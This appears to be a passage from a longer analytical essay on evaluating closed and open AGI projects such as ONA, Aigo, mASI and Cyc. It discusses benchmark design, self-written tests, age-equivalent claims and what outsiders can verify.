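Monty is best described as the beginnings of a cognitive architecture. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) presents a general design that could in principle browse the web or operate scientific instruments, and according to the theory, the brain represents even mathematics with the same kind of map. The tests with household objects cover perception and the movements that support it, so they offer hardly any evidence about mathematics. Leadholm and colleagues themselves call Monty nascent. Teaching the same modules something with no physical shape, such as the layout of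 a website, would test the larger claim more directly.

### ONA against Q-learning

NARS is presented as a complete design for a thinking machine, and one implementation, OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), has been compared with a standard learning method on public tests. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, writes that it should be able to react instantly and plan ahead with strictly limited computing resources. Of the four systems here, only ONA clearly qualifies as a full cognitive architecture.

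ONA attaches two numbers to each belief. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and confidence is n/(n + 1), where n is the total amount of evidence. If moving left has led to the goal in 3 tries out of 4, the belief that it does so has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After 30 successes in 40 tries, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.98. One more failure would lower the frequency to 0.6 in the first case but only to 0.73 in the second, so beliefs based on more evidence are more stable.

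Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and corrects the relevant estimate after each step. In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnusson (2023) ran ONA and Q-learning ten times each on seven small tasks, for 100,000 steps per run. Both are at Stockholm University and do not work on NARS, though Patrick Hammer, ONA's lead developer, advised them.

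Q-learning did better on three tasks: walking along a cliff edge, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on the other four, all versions of FrozenLake, in which the player must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Its advantage was clearest on slippery ice, where a move went in the intended direction only a third of the time. ONA learned to cross, but Q-learning did not do so reliably.

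The set-up favoured each system in some ways. Q-learning received every reward, but ONA received a signal only when it completed a task. That put ONA at a disadvantage in the cliff and taxi tasks, which also penalise wasted steps. In FrozenLake, where the only reward is for reaching the goal, both systems had the same information and ONA won. Q-learning, however, explored less over time, and Beikmohammadi and Magnusson acknowledge that other settings might have helped it on slippery ice.

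In Flappy Bird, ONA received the bird's horizontal and vertical distances from the next gap as separate numbers. The experimenters merged them into one number for Q-learning's table, so different positions could have the same value. Q-learning still won, which makes ONA's loss look worse.

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson conclude that ONA and Q-learning performed comparably on average and that NARS may be a viable substitute for reinforcement learning. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that ONA, with less tuning, can perform about as well as a simple method from around 1990. They didn't test it against the deep learning systems that have since solved much harder games. In an earlier comparison by Hammer on Space Invaders, Pong and a grid robot, ONA was also about as successful as Q-learning, and more consistent.

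A test by Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) is closer to what NARS is supposed to be good at. They trained several learners to balance a pole on a moving cart, changed the task, and later changed it back. Most learners never regained their original performance after the change, and did even worse when the original task returned. Only NARS performed about as well on the original task when it returned as it had before the change. This is direct evidence of retention, although matching its earlier performance doesn't mean that NARS performed well.

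### From one domain to the next

All four systems are unfinished or limited in scope, but outsiders can download their code and rerun published experiments. Other teams building hand-designed systems could also make this possible, even if they expect their systems to do worse than language models on most tests.

A good result in one domain is weak evidence about others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra later reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under ARC Prize's standard conditions. If scores can differ this much between puzzles in the same series, a score on household objects is little evidence of how well a system will handle conversation.

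Case and Danger also tried AlexNot's approach in a second domain, where a version called AlexNot-ODE recovered known equations from physics, biology and business using a small amount of noisy data. This is better evidence of generality than a few more points on ARC would be, but how much better depends on how many changes people had to make for the new domain.

A frozen system could avoid that uncertainty. Suppose ONA learned the seven tasks one after another, keeping its memory, while nobody altered it. The experimenters would compare its progress on the seventh task with that of a fresh copy. If the fresh copy needed 60,000 steps and the experienced one 20,000, the earlier tasks would have saved two-thirds of the practice. If the experienced copy needed 80,000, its earlier learning would have interfered. The experimenters wouldn't need to calculate program length, because both copies would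 start with the same programmed content.

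## Tests that a project writes and scores itself

Beikmohammadi and Magnusson could choose their own tasks for ONA because anyone can download and run it. Aigo.ai keeps its system closed, so outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own tests to judge how well Aigo learns.

It is normal for a team to write its own tests. VERSES's researchers wrote the games for AXIOM, and a team checking whether a recent change broke anything can't wait for an outside examiner. But people who write the questions usually know where their system does badly, so they can unintentionally favour it in choosing the questions, and again in marking the answers if they do that too.

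### Aigo's memory test of August 2023

At the end of August 2023, Aigo's developers tested whether it could learn new facts and answer questions about them. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) compares Aigo's results with those of two leading chatbots of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The developers gave each system 419 simple statements in ordinary English and then asked it 737 questions.

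Some of the statements were related. In one example, Tina wants a dog and a cat, but a later statement corrects this to only a cat. A system that added facts but never revised them would get Tina's wishes wrong.

Aigo began with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person", "animal", "red" and "small". It stores what it learns in a knowledge graph, a network of linked items. Roughly speaking, the first statement would link Tina to both animals, and the correction would remove the link to the dog. The chatbots had to work from their context windows because their weights did not change during the conversation. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

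| System | Context window | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aigo | Uses its own long-term store | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 100,000 tokens | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | 8,000 tokens | Under 1% |

An answer counted as correct if it was on topic, gave the right information from the right source and was grammatical. Voss and Jovanović call this a "reasonable human standard". Their paper doesn't include the full list of questions or the systems' answers. It refers readers to a linked page and to the authors for details and analysis.

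The percentages do not quite fit the 737 questions. Answering 655 correctly would give 88.87% and 656 would give 89.01%, and no whole number of correct answers gives Claude 2's 35.33%. The developers may have averaged several markers' scores or dropped some questions. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison, but it suggests that the paper leaves out a scoring step.

### The questions and the marking

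The paper calls the test "one of our benchmarks" but does not say who wrote the items. If Aigo's staff wrote them, they would have known which kinds of sentence Aigo understands. They might naturally have written "Tina has a red car" rather than "the car Tina ended up with was the red one", a difference that would hardly affect a language model's score. If Aigo correctly answered 90% of questions about plainly worded facts and 40% of questions about awkwardly worded ones, it would score 90% on a test with only plain wording and 65% on an even mixture.

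The paper also doesn't say whether the markers knew which system had given each answer. Hiding the names might not have been enough, because chatbots often have a recognisable style. An outsider could have reduced each reply to the fact it contained, then marked it against a key written in advance. Generous marking could easily be worth a few points, but it is unlikely to account for Aigo's lead of about 395 answers.

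Context length is a more serious problem. The test involved 1,156 messages, counting both statements and questions. If the developers sent them all in one conversation, GPT-4's context window had room for about seven tokens per message, including the reply, so it must have lost most of the conversation. Claude 2 had room for about 87 tokens per message, which would have been enough only if its replies were short.

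GPT-4's score of under 1% means that it got at most seven questions right. Voss and Jovanović write that it was unable to perform the test, which is a better description than the score because a score near zero suggests that GPT-4 failed to learn the facts, when it may not have had access to most of them.

Aigo's developers could reply that this is the weakness they wanted to expose, since they consider lifelong learning essential to AGI and used both chatbots in their standard form. That is a fair answer if the aim is to compare products. To find out whether Aigo's design explains its score, they would have needed a simpler baseline, such as a program that saved the 419 statements in a text file, picked the ten that shared the most words with each question, and passed them to GPT-4. If this program had scored 85%, most of Aigo's advantage would have come from having a long-term store of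 any kind.

In *Introducing GoodAI LTM Benchmark*, Castillo, Davidson and colleagues report that agents with a long-term memory and a context window of 8,000 tokens performed comparably to a version of GPT-4 with a window of 128,000. They also found that having the necessary information available was not enough to solve the tasks. Claude 2 could therefore have had every statement in its window and still answered badly. If so, Aigo's lead over it would reflect a real difference in handling facts.

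GoodAI also tested its own agents on its own benchmark, but it released the benchmark for others to use. In GoodAI's *LTM Benchmark* (2024), a virtual tester holds one very long conversation with the system, mixing information and questions from different tasks. Aigo could take this test, or a current equivalent, without revealing its code. A good score would be more convincing than Aigo's 2023 result because nobody at Aigo would have chosen the questions.

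### Which Aigo took the test

Voss and Jovanović report that, besides the few thousand concepts people had put into Aigo, the 2023 system contained rule systems and hard-coded functions, which they planned to replace with learned structures. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss later explained that the company had added many hand-written language, logic and business rules to make its commercial version work in call centres. He says the company stepped into the Narrow AI Trap "with eyes wide open".

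Rules for interpreting English would probably help in a test made of English statements and questions. Aigo has since removed all the hand-written rules and specialised code, so its current engine is not the one that scored 88.89%. Running the old test on the new engine would help show how much the score depended on them. A score near 89% would be good evidence that the engine no longer needed the rules, although its developers would also have to show that they had not trained it on the same questions.

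Taken at face value, the result shows only that in August 2023 Aigo could retain and correct simple facts from a conversation much better than two leading chatbots in their standard form. This ability is useful in an assistant that has to remember what a customer has said, and language models lacked it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applied tests from human psychology to GPT-4 and GPT-5 and found that storing long-term memories was their weakest area. But remembering a fact for the length of a test is much easier than learning a new skill or retaining knowledge for months.

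The comparison is also out of date. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%, and models such as GPT-6 Astra have since overtaken GPT-5. Nobody outside Aigo appears to have published a repeat of its test. A repeat should use a current model, with whatever long-term memory it normally comes with.

### A faster database

A table in the same paper compares how long Aigo's knowledge graph and Neo4j, a widely used graph database, take to find items. For 1,000 searches, Aigo's graph took 1 millisecond and Neo4j took 838 milliseconds. For a million, the times were about 0.4 seconds and 12 minutes. Again, readers have to ask the authors for the details of the experiment.

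Voss and Jovanović argue that every process in their design constantly consults and updates the graph, so a slow graph would prevent the system from working in real time. If one reply needed 100,000 searches, they would take about 0.05 seconds in Aigo's graph and 74 seconds in Neo4j. This difference is a good reason for the company to have built its own store. Part of it may be the time spent sending each request to a separate program, but Aigo would avoid that delay in normal use too.

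The table, however, compares only the search speed of one component, and Aigo's graph and Neo4j both find the same item. If the developers ran the 737 questions with Neo4j instead, the answers should be just as good but take longer. Search speed can't show whether Aigo stored the right fact about Tina or whether it can form a new concept.

### A mind aged three or four

Voss claims that the company has trained the new engine to roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old, and is now expanding this to five-year-old cognition. He wrote this just over a year after the company returned to AGI development in late 2024. He says the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with "industry-standard cognitive tests", including tests of learning new tasks.

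The post gives no scores and does not name the standard tests. As of October 2026, Aigo does not appear to have published either. Readers therefore cannot tell what the system did to reach the level the company believes it is at.

In child testing, an age equivalent has a precise meaning. A test publisher gives the same test to a large sample of children and finds the typical score at each age. A child's age equivalent is the age at which that child's score would be typical. Suppose a vocabulary test has 60 questions and these invented norms:

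| Age | Median score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 5 | 34 |
| 6 | 39 |

A four-year-old who gets 34 right has an age equivalent of five, but may not think like a five-year-old or even know the same words. The score also isn't very unusual, since about 22% of four-year-olds would do at least as well if their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9. For this reason psychologists often prefer to report a percentile among children of the same age.

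An examiner can also assume a great deal about a child. A four-year-old who knows 27 of the words can almost certainly recognise a parent, look for a toy that has rolled under a chair and tell when a friend is upset. The vocabulary test doesn't cover these abilities because nearly every child in the sample has them, but a program could get 27 words right without having any of them.

Voss has a partial answer to this. Aigo's lessons roughly follow child development and use grounded examples and exercises, so its abilities may develop in a more childlike order than those of a model trained on web pages. But the lessons start at the level of a three-year-old, so Aigo needs another source for what children learn in their first three years about objects, people, and cause and effect.

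He also expects AI systems to have advantages that no child has, such as the potential for photographic memory and much better logic. Rating a system with a single age would hide these advantages. If a system performed like a twelve-year-old on memory, a four-year-old on vocabulary and a two-year-old on understanding other people, its average age would be six, even though its mix of abilities would be unlike any six-year-old's.

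Language models are uneven in a similar way, so no single age describes their abilities. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with another person mistook the model for the human 73% of the time. The article adds that top models of that period often made mistakes few people would, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".

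*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that machine intelligence does not rise along a single scale. On this view, an excellent IQ test result doesn't justify assuming that a system has broad abilities beyond that kind of task, and an obvious mistake doesn't prove that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. If Aigo failed something that every four-year-old can do, it could argue that the failure doesn't rule out general intelligence, but it would then have to accept that passing a test for four-year-olds doesn't justify assuming broad abilities.

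### Search engines and six-year-olds

*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (2017) describes tests in 2014 and 2016 that scored more than 50 AI systems, including Google, Baidu and Siri, on the same scale as people aged 6, 12 and 18. In 2014 the 18-year-olds scored 97 and the 12-year-olds 84.5. Google and Baidu scored much higher in 2016 than in 2014, but still below the six-year-olds.

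That ranking depends partly on how the systems took the test. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015) describes a related scale on which a system scores zero if examiners cannot enter any of the questions. It also gets no points for a question if it takes more than three minutes to reply, or if the first result it returns doesn't contain the answer. One item asks the system to draw a rectangle. A six-year-old can do this, but a search engine that only returns links will fail, however much information it can find.

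The zeros are a reasonable measure of what a system can do for a user, but, much like GPT-4's score on Aigo's test, they are a misleading measure of its reasoning. The same problem could affect Aigo's own age level. In many vocabulary tests for young children, an examiner says a word and the child points to one of several pictures. If Aigo's staff replaced the pictures with written descriptions, the test would be different and the children's norms would no longer apply.

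A project that measures its progress against child development can use some tests written by others. BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* uses the stages of child development to assess vision, language, cognition, motion, learning and value. It publishes rankings based on how often models complete everyday tasks in a simulated home. These rankings let readers compare systems on the same tasks, although an age-based label on a machine is no more reliable when an outsider assigns it. Aigo would first need a way to act in the simulated home, and its developers could reasonably ask for separate results if it had not yet learned to control movement.

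### An outside examiner who knows the theory

Voss and Jovanović make a reasonable case against relying on general benchmarks. They want tests that suit the system's underlying theory, its senses and what it has been learning. A test of legal knowledge would show almost nothing about a system that is still learning what "bigger" means.

They also recognise the risk of testing what a system can do rather than what it should be able to do. They suggest that, ideally, an external party who understands the set-up and the theory very well should develop the benchmarks. They were then preparing a paper called "Benchmarks for Proto-AGI", which does not appear to have come out. In his later post, Voss writes that the employees who create Aigo's lessons also design and build its tests, and he mentions no outside examiner.

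Writing and scoring its own tests helps a project during development, because a teacher who sees that a pupil has misunderstood "bigger" can change the next lesson. But the results are weak evidence for outsiders, even when the staff add a standard test. If the staff know the 60 words in a vocabulary test, they can teach all 60, and the pupil's score then can't be meaningfully compared with the norms, which come from children who had not practised the answers.

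An outside examiner could solve this while still taking Aigo's theory into account. The company would list the concepts and skills in its lessons, then freeze the system. The examiner would write new questions that combine those concepts and skills. If Aigo had learned "bigger" by comparing blocks, and had separately learned about dogs and boxes, the examiner could ask which of two dogs would fit in a small box. Children of three, four and five could answer the same questions through the same interface to provide norms that apply to this test.

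A current language model should take the test too. It would probably answer most verbal questions meant for four-year-olds, so Aigo would need to do more than reach that level to impress. Its result might still be strong if its system got there with far less experience and the company could explain how much the system's teachers had contributed. A small company may find such a test expensive, but at very little cost it could publish the names of the standard tests it already uses, the raw scores and a list of anything its staff changed.

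### People inside the system

Aigo's staff could influence its scores through the questions, the lessons and the marking. In another project, David Kelley and Mathew Twyman developed a cognitive architecture called the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM) and used it in a system called mASI, short for "mediated artificial superintelligence". People called mediators supplied mASI with context and judgements while it was working. The project's reports compared mASI's performance on intelligence tests with that of individuals and groups of people.

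The developers were open about the mediators, whose role is part of the system's name. Any IQ score mASI received reflects the combined work of the mediators and the software, but someone who sees only the score will probably assume that the software earned it alone.

Comparing it with groups was a good idea, because people who discuss a set of puzzles can do much better than they would alone. The following results are invented:

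| Who takes the test | Score |
|---|---|
| The mediators, working alone | 50% on average |
| The same people, as a group | 75% |
| The same people, with the software | 80% |
| The software alone | 10% |

The combined system scores 30 points more than its average mediator but only 5 more than the mediators working as a group. Someone who left out the group's score would credit the architecture with gains that come from teamwork.

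Even those 5 points might come from the software making people write down their reasons and vote, rather than from the architecture. The experimenters could test this by replacing ICOM with a plain online form that collects the same comments and picks the most popular answer. They would also need different, equally difficult puzzles in each round, so that the mediators couldn't improve by remembering the answers.

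An intelligence test makes it especially easy for mediators to help too much, because they can solve the puzzle themselves and include the answer in the "context" they provide. Experimenters could check how often this happened by keeping a complete record of what each mediator entered. They could also run the test with mediators of different ability. If the system's score rose and fell with the mediators' own scores, the mediators would probably be doing most of the reasoning.

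## What outsiders can establish about a closed project

A complete log of the mediators' entries would show how much of mASI's score came from people, but only the project can supply one. Outsiders have had similar trouble with Cyc for forty years. Cycorp has never released the full system, and most claims about it come from Lenat and his staff. But Lenat made many dated predictions, and outside examiners tested systems built on Cyc at least twice, so outsiders can establish more than one might expect about such a closed project.

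### Lenat's predictions

Lenat's program AM ran out of interesting mathematics once it had used up its rules of thumb, and he concluded that a program needs broad knowledge before it can learn much for itself. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes the basic idea of Cyc as writing knowledge in statements of logic, then finding ways to combine them to reach conclusions. Two of Lenat's early test sentences said that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was greatly saddened. To understand them, a program has to know about death and war, and know that a general may mourn an enemy.

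*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) recounts that Lenat first planned to encode the knowledge in 400 sample encyclopaedia articles. The team later decided that Cyc mostly needed what encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already knows it.

Lenat (1995) compared the work on Cyc to priming a pump. A program can't learn much by reading until it understands the text, and it can't understand the text without already knowing a good deal. A reader who knows a few things about boxes and pens, for example, can tell whether a sentence is about a pen for writing or a pen for animals. Lenat proposed that people write about a million axioms by hand, after which Cyc would begin to read for itself and eventually do experiments.

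| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopaedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team changed its plan |
| 1990 | The pump primed by 1995 | Cyc did not start learning on its own |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within about ten years | In 2023 people still checked every new axiom by hand |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 and 30 million in 2022 |

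The estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also changed. Lenat planned on a million axioms in the early 1980s, and he had them by 1995. By 1991 the project put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. In 2015, with 15 million, Lenat considered Cyc to have 95% of the initial knowledge it needed. This looks like what Lakatos called a degenerating programme, although Lenat could reply that nobody had built such a system before and the early figures were bound to be guesses.

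Outsiders could also judge the theory behind the predictions without seeing any code, because Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha had published a good deal of it. In *CYC*, Copeland (1997) examined their treatment of substance, causality, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem (working out what an action leaves unchanged), and found their solutions "disappointingly weak". He thought Lenat's 1990 prediction of human-level breadth and depth of knowledge early in the next century showed that Lenat underestimated these problems. A crude solution might still have been good enough in practice, and Lenat argued that an imperfect scheme of concepts would only make the knowledge base larger, but Copeland's forecast was better than Lenat's.

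### Thirty million assertions

By 2022 Cyc had about 30 million assertions (separately entered facts and rules) and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. On average, a person-year produced about 15,000 assertions and cost about $100,000, which is believable for skilled staff.

Around 1989 the team estimated that encoding one rule took about 80 minutes, including testing. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would produce 1,500 rules, a tenth of the project's overall average of 15,000 assertions per person-year. The staff may have become much faster, software may have imported simple facts in bulk, or most of the 30 million assertions may be much simpler than the rules the team timed. Without access to the knowledge base, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

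The total is also a poor measure of Cyc's knowledge. It would take about 50 million assertions to state individually that no mouse is a moose, and likewise for every other pair among 10,000 species. A single rule that no two species overlap can replace them all. A better knowledge base might therefore contain fewer assertions, so even an accurate count is no substitute for testing what Cyc can do.

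### The crisis questions of 1998

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the abstract of Yuxi Liu's long history of Cyc, which concludes that the project has failed. One of Liu's criticisms is that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. Two outside evaluations are relevant to that claim.

The first belonged to DARPA's High-Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1996 to 2000 to find out whether teams could build very large knowledge bases quickly and use them on realistic problems. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes the tests. In one, two integrated systems answered questions about an international crisis. The company Teknowledge built one system on Cyc. SAIC, a defence contractor, built the other by combining Cyc's most general concepts with several other knowledge bases.

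The examiners set seven batches of roughly 110 questions in June 1998. The first contained sample questions that the teams had received months earlier. The teams then answered a batch of new questions and tried the same ones again four days later, which measured how quickly they could repair their systems. Another new batch tested whether the repairs also helped with questions the teams hadn't seen. The examiners then changed the crisis and repeated the cycle. Experts marked more than 1,500 answers by hand, giving up to three points each for correctness, explanation, sources and how the system had represented the question.

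Both systems improved between test and retest and kept most of the gain on new questions. Teknowledge's system answered more questions than SAIC's and scored higher for correctness in every batch, but the two were closer on the questions each chose to answer. In the first three test batches, both earned full marks for correctness on about 60%, 70% and 60% of their answers. After the examiners changed the crisis, Teknowledge led by about 10 points.

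Cohen and colleagues also looked at each answer's lowest mark across the four criteria, since a user might reject a correct answer with a useless explanation. Neither system did very well by this standard, but Teknowledge's got two or three points about twice as often as SAIC's.

Cyc did less well in another of the programme's tests, in which systems had to work out how an enemy would get round damage such as a bombed bridge. Four teams entered, and the systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University gave the best combinations of coverage and correctness, ahead of both planners built in Cyc.

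The crisis results are good evidence that a team could do useful work with Cyc on questions written by other people. They can't show how much of Teknowledge's lead came from Cyc's common sense, because the two teams also had different staff, software and preparation, and SAIC's system contained part of Cyc too. Teknowledge could have isolated the effect of common sense by rerunning its system without Cyc's general knowledge.

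### A chemistry examination

Project Halo is closer to a benchmark in the usual sense. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer scientific questions and explain its answers. Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues explain in *Project Halo Update* that the first step was to assess the state of the art by having AI experts encode 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement chemistry, a course American students take for university credit.

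Vulcan hired three teams. SRI International, a research institute, worked with Boeing and the University of Texas. Cycorp entered a system called OpenHalo, and the German company Ontoprise built its knowledge base from scratch. The teams had four months and 50 sample questions. Vulcan then isolated their systems on identical servers and released 100 new questions.

The systems could not read the questions in English, so each team had two weeks to translate them into its own formal language. A committee checked that no translation added or left out anything that would help a student who could read both versions. Vulcan's staff ran the systems, and three chemistry professors marked 168 separate parts, giving each part up to one point for the answer and one for the explanation.

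| | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | About 70% | About 70% | Just over 50% |
| Time for the examination | 5 hours | 2 hours | Over 12 hours |
| Time after later improvements | 30 minutes | 9 minutes | About 27 hours |

Most of the professors gave each system more than 40% for correctness on the whole examination. That was comparable to a grade of 3 out of 5, slightly above the human average of 2.82. Vulcan had deliberately set a standard that it expected to expose the technology's weaknesses, so the result was a success for hand-written knowledge in general. SRI scored slightly higher than Ontoprise, which scored slightly higher than Cycorp.

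Cycorp's system, OpenHalo, lost some marks for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. When it couldn't prove one multiple-choice option right, it tried to prove the others wrong, and sometimes returned several letters, which earned no marks. It did slightly better than its rivals on the longer quantitative questions. Its explanations were usually correct, but trivial steps made the chemistry hard to find, and some ran to more than 16 pages.

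All three systems failed when asked how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of it. They had the relevant facts but no method for working out a difference from them. A score alone would not have shown why they failed, but Vulcan and the teams examined every lost mark and sorted the failures by cause.

If Lenat was right that broad knowledge makes it easier to add specialised knowledge, Cycorp should have had an advantage over a team that started from nothing. Cycorp's system, OpenHalo, had a knowledge base about a hundred times as large as either rival's, but the organisers found no measurable benefit from the extra material, even on questions that needed a little common sense.

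Cycorp has some good replies. OpenHalo used only about 14,000 of Cyc's existing concepts. The syllabus left out diagrams and uncertain reasoning, and most of the questions called for chemistry rather than everyday knowledge. SRI also had four chemists help write its rules, while Cycorp's engineers had to interpret the textbook themselves. The examination is therefore weak evidence about Cyc's common sense. It is somewhat stronger evidence that a large store of common-sense knowledge didn't help much when engineers had four months to learn a new subject.

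Liu's claim is too strong if any outside test with published questions and scores counts as a public benchmark. The Halo questions and systems were even free to download. But both tests are more than twenty years old, and Cycorp does not appear to have published a comparable result since. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a public test, was an obvious opportunity. In one of its questions, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and the system must decide which group "they" refers to. Lenat often called this kind of question a touchstone of real understanding, but no score for Cyc seems to be available.

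### Cycorp's case

Lenat's company preferred to point to its customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a firm called Lucid was launched to sell Cyc more widely. By then Lenat considered Cyc largely done, except for specialised subjects such as finance or oncology. Lucid was talking to banks and working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and Cyc was supposed to return suitable patients with the chain of reasoning behind each choice.

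The CIA and Goldman Sachs sought help from Cyc, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. Goldman wanted to detect insider trading. Cycorp has long said that it is profitable and debt-free, and that its employees own most of its shares.

Cycorp's most interesting evidence comes from the Cleveland work, because it concerns how much people had to add to Cyc. Lenat said in 2019 that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. These figures roughly measure incrementality, the extra work that a new task requires, which few projects report even roughly.

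The 95% figure would be more persuasive if outsiders knew which assertions it included. An answer might use one new rule about heart surgery and nineteen old ones stating basic facts, such as that patients are people and that people have hearts. Ordinary medical software can find the same patients without spelling out those basic facts. Cleveland could have built the same search with a conventional database and compared the answers and the hours of work. Liu argues that Cyc's known commercial uses involve standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sell.

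Former employees have made a related complaint in anonymous posts on the forum Hacker News. They describe programmers hand-coding answers to get a demonstration working the next day, while Lenat believed that Cyc had derived those answers from general principles. Nobody has verified these accounts, so they are weak evidence, but the shortcut they describe is the kind that Voss and Jovanović warn about. Outsiders could confirm or refute the accounts if they had a dated log of changes.

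Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context and reasoning on a large scale, have touched most people's lives. This may well be true, and it would make Cyc valuable research, but it doesn't bear much on whether Cyc itself was approaching general intelligence.

Davis suggested in 2016 that the Cyc team choose its own task and show Cyc excelling at it. He wrote that someone asked what interesting thing Cyc had done would be largely at a loss. Davis works on common-sense reasoning himself and considered Cyc the most important project of its kind, so his complaint is harder to dismiss than one from a rival school.

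### Reasons for secrecy

Cyc also shows that "closed" can mean several things. Cycorp's handbook divided the knowledge base into a public part, a larger part for companies and individuals working with Cycorp on DARPA contracts, and a small part that never left the company. Some of the material kept inside the company concerned customers who had signed confidentiality agreements, and some was experimental.

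Companies usually keep a system closed to protect trade secrets. If Cycorp had published its knowledge base, a competitor could have quickly copied $200 million worth of work. That is a strong reason to withhold the knowledge base and the control software. But a company can still publish its system's score on a chemistry examination, the number of questions it got wrong, and the hours staff spent preparing it, because a competitor can't build Cyc from these. Similarly, a confidentiality agreement that protects a hospital's records doesn't stop a company from testing its system on questions that contain no hospital data.

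Funding gives projects a more mixed set of reasons to stay closed. A small company may have nobody to write manuals or answer questions from outside users, and supporting an open release can take more work than making one. Cycorp said it discontinued OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, partly because separate copies had diverged and confused people. A company may also fear, understandably, that one bad result will frighten investors, but investors are among the people who most need to know about it. Public funders have an even stronger claim to know, and by 2002 the US military had provided about $25 million of the $60 million spent on Cyc.

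A project may also fear misuse, especially if its system could find weaknesses in computer networks or help someone make a weapon, and it should then keep the code and the dangerous answers private. But a project that says its system is dangerous is making a claim about the system's abilities, and it should let a few trusted examiners check that claim. Fear of misuse is a poor reason to hide failures on harmless tasks, such as learning a card game.

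### Demonstrations, patents and revenue

Projects that publish few test results often offer other evidence. Demonstrations are the easiest to arrange, but their main weakness is that the project chooses which results to show. Six months before the anthrax letters of 2001, Cyc reportedly generated a warning that terrorists might send anthrax through the post. In another exercise, about an attack on the Hoover Dam, it generated a scenario in which al-Qaeda had trained a school of 1,000 dolphins to carry explosives. To judge the anthrax warning, a reader would need the full list of Cyc's warnings from that period and the number that came true.

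Private trials are weak evidence if a project announces only the good ones. Suppose a system is no better than its rivals but has a 20% chance of appearing to win any one trial by luck. After ten independent trials, the chance of at least one apparent win is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in 2015 that several organisations had evaluated Cyc without publishing the results. Those results may have been excellent, but outsiders can't count them as evidence for Cyc.

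A patent is better evidence of what a project has invented than of how well it works. The applicant has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, and an examiner checks whether it is new and not obvious. The examiner doesn't normally run the program or compare it with a baseline. A patent can still help outsiders because it makes the method public while protecting the owner's right to exploit it, so the company can no longer claim that the method itself is secret.

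Revenue is harder to fake than a demonstration because customers have to pay. Aigo claims more than $100 million in enterprise revenue. If the figure is accurate, businesses found its assistants useful, and the company can build software that holds up when the public uses it. But the commercial version relied on hand-written rules that Aigo has since removed, so outsiders can learn very little from the revenue about the engine the company is developing now.

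Sales figures would be better evidence of generality if a company also reported how much work each customer required. Imagine two companies that each earn $10 million from 20 customers. One spends 2,000 programmer hours on every new customer. The other spends 2,000 on its first customer but only 200 on its twentieth, even though the twentieth is in a completely different business. Only the second company has evidence that its system is becoming easier to extend. Renewal figures would also be useful, because a customer who renews has used the product, while a new one may only have seen a demonstration.

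### Open code without open results

Publishing a project's code does not ensure that outsiders will use it. Cycorp released OpenCyc, a partial version of its system, in 2001, issued the last version in 2012 and withdrew it in 2017. Researchers could also apply for a larger version called ResearchCyc, but neither attracted much outside use. In ResearchCyc, just choosing the right context for a new fact could take a trained specialist several minutes.

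Even a thorough study of OpenCyc could not have settled the argument about Cyc, because OpenCyc contained only a subset of Cyc's knowledge base and lagged well behind the private version. Cycorp could have attributed a failed test to the missing parts, and a successful one would not have shown outsiders what those parts contributed.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that many papers in the field describe an architecture without enough technical detail for a reader to rebuild it or reproduce its results, and that few architectures have many users outside the group that made them. ACT-R and Soar are the main exceptions. Outside users are valuable because they try things the developers didn't plan for and have less reason to keep quiet about failures.

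Closed projects are the exception in AGI research. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, identified 45 AGI projects in a 2017 survey and found that most published open-source code. He and his colleagues counted 72 active projects in 2020. Both surveys recorded whether a project released code, which is much easier to establish than whether anyone else had gotten the code to do what the project claimed.

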